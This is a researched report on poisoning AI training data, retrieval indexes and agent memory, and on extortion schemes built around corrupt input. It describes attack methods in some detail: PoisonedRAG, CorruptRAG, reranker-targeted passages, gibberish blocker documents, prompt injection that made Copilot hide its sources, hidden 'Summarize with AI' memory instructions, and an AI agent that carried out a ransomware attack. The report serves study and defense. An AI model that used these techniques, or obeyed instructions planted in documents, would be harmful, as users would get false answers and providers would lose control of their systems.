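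Mathematical guarantees have the same weakness. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that a scoring system can keep any one voter from moving a score by more than a small chosen amount, but someone with 1,000 accounts counts as 1,000 voters. The limit still forces the attacker to run many accounts that look unconnected, which is harder than buying them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for ratings that arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals, since either pattern suggests a script.

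### Repeating a falsehood during updates

Some providers also update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text, which may include saved conversations. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested what happens when that text repeats falsehoods. They chose 52 well-established facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest-running animal, and gave each a plausible false alternative (the tiger). They wrote both versions in the style of news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, then trained models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights on different mixtures of the two. To see which version a model favored, they calculated

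ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. A negative value means that the false answer has become the likelier one, which Churina and colleagues call a change of belief.

When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when 50% of the statements were false, and to more than 55% when 90% or 100% were. The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for "moderate poisoning (50–100%)," but in the paper's results the rate was that high only when 90% or 100% of the statements were false.

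The training text also contained only these 52 facts, whereas a real update would include a vast amount of text on other subjects. The percentages therefore compare false statements with true ones about the same fact. An attacker could not outnumber everything written about cheetahs, but could perhaps write most of the text about a new dishwasher's warranty. Churina and colleagues did not test such obscure facts mixed into ordinary text.

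A model's preference stayed the same for long stretches of training and then flipped quickly. When all the statements were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or some 4,000 short passages, fewer than 80 per fact. A provider that checks only whether answers are correct could find no problem shortly before a flip. Soon after a flip, models could produce fluent justifications for the false answer.

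### From a false fact to a wrong decision

Asking a model about a planted fact doesn't reveal what happens when it has to use that fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion weights, on 1,000 false statements per country about its capital. They trained matching models on true statements. Each model then took part in a game in which a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether the capital was one of four named cities, and none contained a trigger.

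In Tian and Rizoiu's direct tests, the models favored the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, however, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the truthfully trained models. Overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, more than the additional false picks account for. Some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, and this mixture could lead the program to a third city.

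Further training on true statements did not always repair the damage. In one set of three runs, it brought the direct preference for the true capital back to 96.4–100%, but the program then picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The program was right 88.4% of the time with a model that received the same correction but had never seen the false statements. In those three runs, the false statements had replaced the true ones in the training text. When Tian and Rizoiu added false statements alongside true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. This second setup is closer to what a provider would face, since an attacker can usually add text but not remove other people's.

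Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose, but Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. After training in which the misleading posts made up 1.76% of the text, models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for the false figure would have missed more than half of them. In a separate test, the researchers corrected the number to 24 but kept the phrase "arrests for arson," and the models still asserted arrests in 58.3% of their answers.

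## False documents in what a system looks up

In experiments, one to five false passages among millions were enough to change a system's answer to a chosen question. That is far less text than an attacker needs to poison a training set. But the passages usually affect only the question the attacker wrote them for. In most experiments, the researchers also added the passages to the database themselves.

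### How a system picks its passages

Before anyone asks a question, indexing software cuts each document into passages, often of about 100 words. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the length is a compromise, because a long passage can obscure its main point and a short one can lose its meaning. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, which goes into the vector index.

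When a customer asks the appliance stores' assistant a question, the software turns that question into a vector too. It compares this with the vectors of the stored passages and gives the language model the closest few, typically five or ten, to base its answer on.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. To get q · d, the software multiplies the first number in q by the first in d, the second by the second and so on, then adds up the results. Each vector's length, |q| or |d|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

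Suppose vectors had only two numbers. A customer asks how long they have to return a dishwasher, and the question's vector is (3, 4). The official return policy has the vector (4, 3), so its similarity to the question is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. An attacker has posted on the customer forum that the limit is seven days, and the post's vector is (8, 15). Its similarity is (24 + 60) / (5 × 17), or about 0.99. The post scores higher because it covers only this question, while the official policy also covers receipts, refunds and exceptions.

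Now suppose the attacker plants five such posts, with similarities between 0.97 and 0.99. If the software fetches five passages, all five will be planted posts. The official policy comes sixth, so the model never receives it, and nothing it does receive contradicts the seven-day limit. With a single planted post, the official policy would come second, and the model would have to choose between seven days and thirty.

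### Five planted passages

A planted passage works only if the software fetches it and the model gives the false answer after reading it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built each passage from two parts, one for each condition. The first part was the question itself, which is close to what a user asks. The second was a statement of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that presented the false answer as fact. They tested each statement by giving it to a model as the only source and checking whether the model repeated the false answer. Producing a statement that passed took about two attempts on average.

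The researchers added five passages per question to a database of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and the system fetched five passages for each question. Across 100 factual questions, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The rate ranged from 88% to 97% across eight language models, and was still 95% with a database of 21 million passages.

Neither part of the passage worked as well alone. When the planted text contained only the question, the software always fetched it, but the system gave the false answer 3% of the time. When it contained only the false statement, planted text filled about half of the five places, and the system gave the false answer 69% of the time.

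The attacker in this experiment couldn't see the database or send questions to the model, but did know the question in advance. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time.

A larger weakness of the experiment is that the planted passages could make up everything the model retrieved, as in the dishwasher example. The results therefore show that a model will usually repeat a false claim when it has little other information, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when it also receives accurate passages. When Zou and colleagues fetched more than five passages, so that genuine ones were among them, the success rate fell.

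### One planted passage

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) present CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one passage per question because they considered planting five too much work and too easy to notice. Since the model will probably also receive passages with the correct answer, the planted passage describes that answer as outdated and presents the false one as current. In a second version, a language model rewrites the planted passage as fluent prose, which lets the passage affect related questions too.

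*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) gives the original success rates as 95–97% and tests whether they hold for other kinds of systems. Korn planted one CorruptRAG passage for each of 921 questions and compared it with a plainly written false passage. All four systems used the same language model, GPT-5-mini. The percentages below are the attack's success rates on questions that each system had answered correctly before the attack.

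| System | Plain false passage | CorruptRAG passage |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches ten passages once, then answers | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search again before answering | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Ten agents with one passage each, which debate the answer | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive system that works through about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The debating system is less useful than its row suggests, because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. The recursive system did best, but Korn could not tell whether it reasoned better about the contradiction or had more genuine passages to compare with the false one. Korn used only questions for which the ordinary search found a correct passage, so an attack might work better on a subject that the database barely covers, such as a newly released dishwasher.

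The plain passages failed partly because the software often didn't fetch them. The first system fetched them for about 61.5% of questions, compared with nearly 100% for CorruptRAG's passages. When it did fetch one, it gave the false answer to about half the questions it had previously got right. Similar damage could happen without an attacker, for example if someone forgot to delete an old return policy.

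### Getting past a second check

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and keeps only the best matches. This takes more computation than comparing vectors, so the system first narrows the choice. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the software fetched 100 candidates and the reranker kept five.

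The reranker was trained only on ordinary text, yet it stopped many older attacks. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8%. The first version of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to 3.0%, and the fluent version from 85.0% to 27.2%. Yang and colleagues think that a reranker can detect when a question inserted into a passage doesn't fit the surrounding text. They also added the question to every candidate, which removed the planted passages' main advantage.

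They then designed an attack to target the reranker. A language model wrote false passages in the direct, confident style that rerankers score highly, and software changed about 1% of the characters to raise the passages' scores further. This attack succeeded 72.2% of the time with five passages and 58.6% with one. Choosing the character changes requires a copy of the reranker, which an attacker can get if the provider uses a public one. Without those changes, the attack still succeeded 63.0% of the time with five passages.

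These rates come from a weak system that answered only 37.4% of the questions correctly with the reranker and no attack, so it often had little good evidence to counter the false passages. On a collection of web pages, the full attack succeeded 53.0% of the time with five passages and 31.6% with one.

Other systems look for and discard groups of suspiciously similar passages, which works well against PoisonedRAG because its five passages resemble one another. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoided this resemblance by using more varied passages. Four supported the same false answer in different styles and with different reasons, and the fifth cast doubt on the evidence for the correct answer.

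PoisonedRAG succeeded 2.3% of the time against one such filter, and the new attack succeeded 29.0% of the time. Across three language models and nine system designs, PoisonedRAG's average success rate was 53.4% and the new attack's was 67.4%. Both attacks succeeded about 90% of the time without any filter, so the variety helps mainly against systems that compare passages with one another. The new attack's advantage was smaller on a second set of questions, where PoisonedRAG did better in 9 of 27 combinations of model and design. Each set had only 100 questions.

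### Documents that stop a system from answering

All of these are integrity attacks. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) demonstrated an availability attack. A planted "blocker" document makes the system decline to answer a chosen question, usually by saying that it lacks the information. A user is unlikely to suspect an attack, because assistants often say this when there has been no attack, and there is no false claim to check.

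A blocker contains the question followed by 50 tokens that look like gibberish. Including the question makes the software fetch the blocker. Shafran and colleagues found the tokens by replacing one at a time, asking the system the question again, and keeping the changes that brought its reply closer to a refusal.

With six small downloadable models, one blocker stopped the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had previously answered, even though the system also received four genuine passages. The software fetched the blockers for more than 97% of the questions they targeted and never for any other question.

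This is the closest laboratory match to holding a service hostage with data. An extortionist could name a question in the demand and let the provider see the assistant fail to answer it. A promise to stop would also be easier to keep than with a poisoned model, since removing the document restores the answer. But the provider can remove the document too, and would know from the named question where to look. Shafran and colleagues considered other motives, such as a business owner wanting to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries.

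Blocking a whole service this way would take a huge amount of work. Each round of trial and error tested 32 versions of the document, and the average blocker took 160 rounds, or about 5,000 versions. At that rate, blocking 1,000 common questions would take about five million tests, and the attacker would have to get each version into the index before testing it.

An attacker could instead prepare blockers on a private copy of the system, but these blockers rarely worked on a different model. Blockers made for one small model blocked at most 19% of questions on another small model and at most 13% on larger models, including commercial ones of the time. Blockers that Shafran and colleagues built directly against three commercial models blocked one to three questions out of ten. Those models are now about two years old, and the test was too small to show whether newer ones would be harder to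 block.

When users phrased the question differently, the blockers' success rate fell to between 2% and 16%. Their gibberish also gives them an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for genuine passages, so a filter can spot them easily.

A hidden instruction telling the model to refuse is much easier to write than the gibberish, and it blocked up to 90% of questions in some tests. However, this is prompt injection, which fails if the model ignores instructions in the documents it reads. Shafran and colleagues also had GPT-4 write blockers in normal prose without instructions. These would be harder to filter out, but they were usually much less effective than the gibberish.

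### Who can write to the index

Most of these studies assume that the attacker can add text to the database, and the researchers added it to their own copy. The studies differ considerably in what else the attacker needs. The last row describes a test on a commercial product.

| Study | Texts planted per question | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | The question |
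| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | The question and its correct answer |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 or 5 | The question and, for the strongest version, a copy of the reranker |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 | The question and its correct answer |
| Shafran and colleagues | 1 | The exact question, and thousands of edits and test queries |
| RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot* | 1 | An employee's access to shared files |

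Adding a false document to a public web index is easy because anyone can publish a page, but getting a system to fetch that page is harder. The experiments searched fixed collections and ranked passages by their text. A search engine that also considers a site's reputation would probably rank an unknown page lower, but none of these studies tested one.

Zou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, and cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate of how many articles an attacker could alter. That estimate applies only to databases built from periodic snapshots. An index that follows the live site would lose a false edit at the first refresh after volunteers removed it.

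A firm's internal files are harder for an outsider to reach, but a false document there competes with fewer others. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's own files. They set up a fictional company whose genuine sales report showed that sales were rising. A saleswoman with no special permissions saved a false report of falling sales to a shared drive.

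The false report alone did not work. When the sales director asked about sales, Copilot presented both reports with links to each, which would probably have made the director suspicious. The attack succeeded when the saleswoman's document also contained an instruction to prefer it over other documents, which led Copilot to leave out the genuine report. Another instruction made Copilot omit the links to its sources. The successful attacks therefore combined poisoning with prompt injection. Microsoft may have changed the product since 2024.

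RoyChowdhury and colleagues also found that a document could still affect Copilot's answers after someone had deleted it. A provider that deletes a planted file therefore needs to ask the question again to check that the false answer has gone.

An outside extortionist would need a dishonest employee or a stolen account to do the same, unless the firm indexes material from outsiders, as the appliance stores do. An employee takes a greater personal risk, because a shared drive normally records who saved each file.

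Researchers have paid much less attention to keeping false documents out of the index than to exploiting them once they are in. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that 42 of 64 papers on attacks involved planting false material before the search, but only 4 of 56 papers on defenses focused on protecting the database.

### False entries in an agent's memory

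Some AI agents write their own documents to look up later. An agent might save a customer's delivery address or a note on how it solved an earlier problem, then fetch it in a later session. If the agent reads a false claim on a web page and saves it, the claim can affect the agent's work long after the agent has left the page.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into three stages. The agent must save the false information, fetch it for a later request and then act on it. The overall chance of success is

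P(success) = P(saved) × P(fetched) × P(used)

where the second and third probabilities each assume that the attack has passed the previous stage. If each were 80%, the attack would succeed about half the time. The agent may summarize or rewrite what it reads before saving it, so the attacker can't be sure what the note will say.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that six kinds of memory attack succeeded an average of 50.46% of the time in tests on two agents. The attacks worked better when an agent saved and fetched notes more freely, which also makes a memory useful. Existing defenses against prompt injection gave only partial protection.

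Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the attackers had different kinds of access. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the stored entries poisoned, but the attacker could write directly to the store. An outsider would normally have to break in to do that. In other studies, the attacker could only talk to the agent, or only change a web page that it visited. Changing a web page is the most realistic method for a stranger because it requires no contact with the provider. According to the survey, some studies also measure how often an agent acts on a false note without counting the cases where it never saved the note, which makes the attack look more reliable than it is.

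If each customer's agent has its own memory, an attacker has to mislead each agent separately. A memory shared by all customers would be a better target for an extortionist, because one false note could affect all of them.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes false notes that have no effect until a user makes a matching request, such as asking an agent to send an email or schedule a meeting. This delay makes the attacks difficult to investigate, because the web page a note came from may have changed or disappeared by then.

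## Threats to flood a service with false input unless paid

An extortionist who threatens to poison an AI provider's data has to tell the provider, because nobody pays to stop an attack they don't know about. Most people who corrupt AI data outside the laboratory hope that nobody will notice, such as an advertiser who wants a chatbot to repeat a planted recommendation without the user asking where it came from. Criminals have demanded money from website owners and small businesses by threatening them with fake traffic and fake reviews. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone threatening to poison a large AI provider's data unless it paid.

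### Why people corrupt AI data

Some people flood services with false input to spread propaganda. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. DFRLab concluded in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network almost certainly exists to shape the answers of certain language models. It found the network's pages in the Common Crawl archive and saw further signs that language models had taken in the material. This is good evidence that the propaganda reaches the archive, but weaker evidence that it changes what models tell people. In Graf and colleagues' tests, filters removed most pages before training, but a network that publishes millions of pages could still have many left.

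Some companies try to influence AI assistants to sell their products. Microsoft (2026) described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contain hidden instructions. Clicking a button sends the visitor's AI assistant instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first in later conversations. Microsoft found more than 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, counting all attempts whether or not they changed an assistant's recommendations. This technique is prompt injection aimed at an assistant's memory. Sellers also plant ordinary text. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking accused peptide and hormone companies of posting disguised promotions there for chatbots to collect.

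*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes an activist project that began in January 2026. Poison Fountain gives website owners links they can hide in their pages to lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty code. Its organizers regard machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." A source told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies.

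At launch, nobody knew how many websites would join or whether developers could easily filter out the code. Halder and colleagues found that damage to a whole model depends on the poisoned share of its data, so the project would need a great many websites.

A Reddit group called r/poisonai got a visible result with much less effort. In June 2026, a post claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after catching it from Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly died two days earlier at age 205. For some time after, people who asked DuckDuckGo's AI search got a summary stating that Trump was dead, AdNews reported in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). DuckDuckGo appears to have since stopped giving that answer.

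The summary probably relied on posts that the search engine had looked up, although AdNews describes the model as having absorbed the story, which suggests training. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates from June 25, less than three weeks after the supposed death. Pretraining and releasing a new model normally takes much longer. Reporters seldom write articles to confirm that a president is alive, so the search may have found little to contradict the posts saying he had died of rabies.

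Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts were clearly satire. Readers of the posts would have seen that, but people who asked DuckDuckGo's AI saw only its summary.

### Poisoning as bargaining power

r/poisonai and Poison Fountain belong to a loose movement whose aim, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, is to make future AI models too unreliable to be useful. Poison Fountain's published aim is damage, and it offers AI companies no terms on which it would stop. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Data Leverage*, proposed using poisoning to negotiate.

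Search engines, recommendation systems and other profitable products depend on data that the public supplies. Vincent and colleagues argue that a group could therefore damage a company's products, or threaten to, until the company agreed to protect privacy better or share its profits more fairly. They describe three methods: withholding or deleting data (which they call a data strike), supplying false data, and giving good data to a competitor.

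A small group can have a much larger effect by poisoning data than by going on strike. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which false data making up 3% of a training set, or even less than 1%, meaningfully changed a classifier. By contrast, a model trained on a huge dataset loses little when a few people strike by withdrawing their data.

But if the company finds and deletes the false data, the group has only withheld its real data, so the poisoning has the effect of a small strike. Its engineers can also keep improving detection. Vincent and colleagues judged poisoning to have the highest barriers to entry of the three methods and the most serious legal and ethical problems. It requires deception, may break computer fraud laws, and harms other users. Someone who lies on a dating site, for example, worsens the recommendations other people receive. They add that the people best able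 to do it are machine learning researchers and other technologists, who are already relatively privileged. Poison Fountain's reported members fit that description.

A campaign that threatens to poison a company's data unless it changes its privacy policy has most of the elements of an extortion attempt. The main difference is that the organizers do not demand money for themselves. An essay in Stuff (2026) compares data poisoning with Rosa Parks's protest on a segregated bus and with hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. The salt is the better comparison because poisoned data works only while the company fails to recognize it, whereas Parks acted openly.

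One of Vincent and colleagues' examples is AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks every advertisement a user sees, so that the advertising company learns nothing from the clicks. Extortionists have threatened to generate fake clicks unless they are paid.

### Fake clicks and suspended advertising accounts

Google's AdSense program places advertisements on other people's websites and pays the owners. A dishonest owner can earn more by clicking the advertisements or sending bots to do it, so Google's software looks for fake traffic and restricts the accounts of websites that receive it.

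In February 2020, KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a security news site, published an email sent to one of its readers. The sender demanded $5,000 in bitcoin. If the reader didn't pay, bots using thousands of internet addresses would flood the reader's website and open every advertisement repeatedly. The sender predicted that the site's income would rise briefly, until Google's software recognized the traffic as fake. Google would then limit the site's advertisements and refund the advertisers. The sender wrote that the restriction would usually last about a month and that a second flood could make it permanent.

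The threat depends on Google's software being good at detecting fake traffic, because Google could then wrongly blame the website's owner for it. In a hypothetical case, Google finds fake traffic on 10,000 websites, arranged by the owners in 9,900 cases and by saboteurs in 100. If Google restricts all 10,000 accounts, it blames the right person 99% of the time, but all 100 sabotaged owners lose income. The rarer sabotage is, the more reasonable it seems to blame the owner, and the less protection a sabotaged owner has. Detecting more fake traffic doesn't help these owners unless Google also considers who sent it.

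The sender offered little proof. The email began with the wording of a warning that Google might send, which anyone could copy or invent. The reader thought the threat was probably empty but then noticed that AdSense had detected much more invalid traffic on the account over the previous month. The sender may have caused the increase as a demonstration, or Google may have been catching more invalid traffic, since it had recently announced that it was improving its detection.

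Google told KrebsOnSecurity that such sabotage was "extremely rare in practice" and that its systems looked for signs of it before penalizing anyone. It advised owners to stop communicating with the sender and report the threat through an online form. The statement contained no figures, and as of 2026 Google does not appear to have published any on AdSense sabotage since. The email is evidence of a real threat but not of a successful attack, because KrebsOnSecurity did not report that anyone had paid or that the bots had arrived.

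### One-star reviews and a fee to remove them

Extortion with fake reviews is much better documented. In a July 2022 notice, Google acknowledged that scammers were threatening businesses with one-star reviews unless they sent gift cards. Search Engine Roundtable reproduced the notice in *Google Taking Action On Recent One-Star Review Scams & Blackmail Threats* (2022). By 2025, scammers were often posting the reviews before demanding payment.

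One night in October 2025, someone posted 39 one-star reviews of Provenance, a small restaurant in Philadelphia. Its Google Maps rating fell from 4.8 to 3.9. A 40th review, by a user called Alexander, gave the owner a WhatsApp number to contact about removing the others. At least half a dozen other restaurants in the city received similar reviews and offers. Some of the reviews were plainly false. One complained that Provenance's delivery arrived cold, although the restaurant serves only tasting menus on its premises.

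In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google review scammers target some of Philly's top restaurants* (2025), Alexander told a reporter that removal cost $250, payable through a money-transfer service. As proof, he offered to delete one review of the customer's choice before being paid. Deleting it would be far stronger evidence than the AdSense email, because a bluffer with no connection to the reviews could not do it. Alexander nevertheless claimed not to know who had posted them.

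The scheme exploits two automated steps. Google's moderation software decides whether to publish each review, and Google Maps then includes the published ones in the business's rating. The extortionist wants Google to mistake the fake reviews for real ones, so better detection weakens the threat.

If a rating is a simple average, a business with *n* reviews averaging *r* stars will have the following rating after *k* one-star reviews:

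(nr + k) / (n + k)

The fall in Provenance's rating from 4.8 to 3.9 suggests that it had only about 125 reviews. With 2,000 reviews, its rating would have fallen only to 4.7 in the same attack. This is probably one reason the scammers choose small businesses.

Honest customers can't easily repair the damage. To restore an average rating of r after a single one-star review, a business needs (r − 1) / (5 − r) new five-star reviews, which is a large number if r is high.

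| Rating before the attack | Five-star reviews needed to cancel one fake | Five-star reviews needed to cancel 39 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3 | 117 |
| 4.5 | 7 | 273 |
| 4.8 | 19 | 741 |
| 5.0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The rating of Mish Mish, another of the Philadelphia restaurants, fell from 4.5 to 3.8. After its owner asked for help on social media, more than 85 customers posted five-star reviews, but the rating rose only to 4.3.

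Other victims found that paying once did not end the demands. Natalia Piper, a building contractor in Los Angeles, paid $150 to someone using a Bangladeshi phone number and then $100 to someone using a Pakistani one. Weeks later, ten more fake reviews appeared. The Star's *Small businesses face a new threat* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Kay Dean, a former federal investigator who tracks fake reviews, had identified more than 150 targeted businesses worldwide. One account that attacked Piper had also posted negative reviews of more than 30 other businesses, including a drywall company in Washington State and a locksmith in Switzerland. Dean argued that Google should be able to spot such patterns easily.

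In Philadelphia, owners had to flag each fake review to Google separately, and most were still online on Monday evening, five days after the attack on Provenance. Google removed them within hours of the Inquirer's article the next day, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Provenance's rating had returned to 4.8. Google could recognize the reviews as fake once it looked into them, so the delay probably came from its process for handling complaints.

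That week, Google announced a form for businesses to report extortion directly (Richardson, *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, 2025). Google's *Report negative review extortion scams on your Business Profile* tells owners to submit screenshots of the demand, with dates and the sender's contact details, and not to engage with the extortionist. Owners who don't engage may find it hard to collect that evidence. Alexander's public review offered to remove the others but did not mention a price, so a restaurant that followed Google's advice might have had no explicit demand for money to submit.

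In April 2026, Google announced further changes in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026). It said its software could now recognize patterns typical of these scams before the reviews appeared. If a business received a sudden burst of fake reviews, Google would remove them, temporarily stop accepting new ones, alert the owner and display a notice explaining the pause. Google also reported that in 2025 it had blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews that broke its rules, published more than 1 billion others, and restricted more than 782,000 accounts. It did not say how many of the rule-breaking reviews involved extortion, how long they had stayed online or how many honest reviews it had removed by mistake.

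These figures also predate the new measures, so they can't show whether the measures work. The Washington Times (2026) was still reporting new victims in January. Pausing reviews also blocks honest customers. Someone could post obvious fakes to freeze a competitor's page, or the software could misclassify a rush of support like Mish Mish's as an attack.

### When the platform's customer is the victim

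In both schemes, the extortionist threatens Google's customer and uses Google's system to do the harm. Only Google can lift a suspension or take down a review the extortionist won't delete, but it has less reason to hurry than the customer, who is losing income. A 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule bans buying and selling fake reviews but places no new duties on platforms. Federal law also largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

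AI services have customers in the same position. If the appliance stores' provider rents its model from a supplier, the supplier may suspend accounts that send abusive requests. An extortionist could threaten to type such requests into the stores' public assistant until the supplier cut the provider off. This hypothetical scheme is the AdSense threat with a different automated penalty. It would require no false documents and no training, so defenses against poisoning would not stop it.

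### Floods aimed at the provider itself

Extortionists have threatened providers directly for years with ransom denial-of-service attacks. They tell a company that unless it pays, they will flood its servers with so much traffic that real users can't get through. The traffic usually comes from many computers at once, which makes it hard to block.

ProtonMail, a Swiss encrypted email provider, received such a demand on November 3, 2015. According to the company, a short attack then took its service offline for about 15 minutes. Much larger attacks followed the next day and also disrupted the data center and internet companies that ProtonMail relied on, along with hundreds of their other customers. Under pressure from those companies, ProtonMail paid about $6,000 in bitcoin, but the attacks continued.

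Threats to flood a company's servers with traffic unless it pays are the closest established precedent for extorting an AI provider with corrupt input, because the attacker makes the demand directly to the company that controls the targeted system. But a traffic flood works through volume and can succeed even if the servers accept no false data.

### No confirmed case against a large AI provider

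In the nearest known case, the extortion victim was an art website, and AI companies were only the threatened destination for its stolen data. *LunaLock Ransomware threatens victims by feeding stolen data to AI models* (Paganini, 2025) reports that a group called LunaLock broke into Artists&Clients, a website where people hire artists, in late August 2025 and demanded $50,000. 404 Media's *Hackers Threaten to Submit Artists' Data to AI Models* reported that the group threatened to publish the site's data and submit all the artwork to AI companies for training. The art was genuine, so training on it would not have poisoned the models.

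*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a long study for an Israeli security institute, includes cybercriminals among those who could plausibly poison AI data, but none of its four main cases involves extortion. The cases are Tay, the Pravda network, the research on Wikipedia and LAION, and a study of poisoned medical data.

A real threat of this kind could easily stay secret. In 2025, a hacking group threatened to publish data about customers of the software company Salesforce. The company told its customers that it would not pay, as Bloomberg's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025) reported. Those customers needed to know because the stolen data concerned them. A provider that receives a threat to plant false documents has lost no customer data, so it has less reason to tell anyone. It may prefer to stay silent, since an announcement could encourage imitators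 and make users doubt its answers.

The provider might not recognize a genuine threat. It receives spam and empty threats like any other company, and its models make mistakes even when no one has tampered with their input. An expert told Fortune (2025) that it is fairly easy to detect that a model has stopped responding, but harder to detect that it has become less capable. Even if the provider took the threat seriously, it might record the incident as spam, fraud or a denial-of-service attempt, because corrupt-input extortion has no established name. If the extortionist sent the demand to one of the provider's customers instead, as in the AdSense and review schemes, the provider might never see it.

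None of this shows that hidden cases exist. Extortionists may prefer reviews because they are cheap and work within hours. One seller quoted the New York Times a price of $100 for 20 reviews. Review extortion became public partly because it targeted so many people, some of whom talked to reporters. There are far fewer large AI providers, so an absence of reports would be weak evidence that none has received a demand.

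## Ransom demands after a break-in

An intruder inside a provider's systems may be able to lock, destroy, publish or secretly change its files, and so can make threats that a stranger with a forum account cannot. Criminals have long demanded money over locked and stolen files, and in July 2026 a security company described ransomware written with AI models in mind. The threat of secret changes is the hardest for a provider to disprove, but there is little evidence that anyone has used it to demand money from one.

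### Locking, destroying, publishing and altering

Ransomware usually encrypts files so that only someone with the right key can read them, and the attacker then offers to sell the key. Other attackers delete or overwrite files and may offer to sell back copies made beforehand. Others leave the originals intact but threaten to publish stolen copies unless the victim pays. Many ransomware groups now combine this threat with encryption.

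With silent alteration, the provider still has all its files and the service still runs. The attacker claims to have changed something, such as a few training examples or some of a model's weights, and offers to reveal the change. The provider can check different things in each case.

| Threat | What the provider can check before paying | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Locked files | Whether the attacker can unlock a sample file | Whether the attacker will hand over a key that unlocks everything |
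| Destroyed files | Whether the attacker can produce a sample from a copy | Whether the attacker has the rest |
| Publication | Whether the stolen samples are genuine | Whether the attacker will delete every copy |
| Silent alteration | Whether a change that the attacker points out is real | Whether there are others |

A clean backup removes most of the attacker's leverage over locked or destroyed files, but it doesn't help against a threat to publish stolen data, because the attacker still has a copy.

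### A ransom note without a key

Encrypted files are effectively destroyed if nobody kept the key, but the victim can't tell from the files whether anyone did. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), written for the cloud security software company Sysdig, describes an attack in which nobody kept the key. Sysdig calls the attacker JadePuffer and considers the attack the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish.

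The AI agent got in through a server running Langflow, a tool for building applications with language models. A flaw let anyone run programs on the server without a password, although The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* reports that a fix had been available for over a year. After collecting passwords from the server, the agent attacked a separate database server and logged in as an administrator. Sysdig doesn't know where the agent got the administrator's login details.

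The database held 1,342 configuration records, the settings that a company's programs use to find and work with one another. The agent encrypted the records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in a new table. Its program generated a random key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. But the agent read the output of its other commands, so a copy of the key might have survived in its session log.

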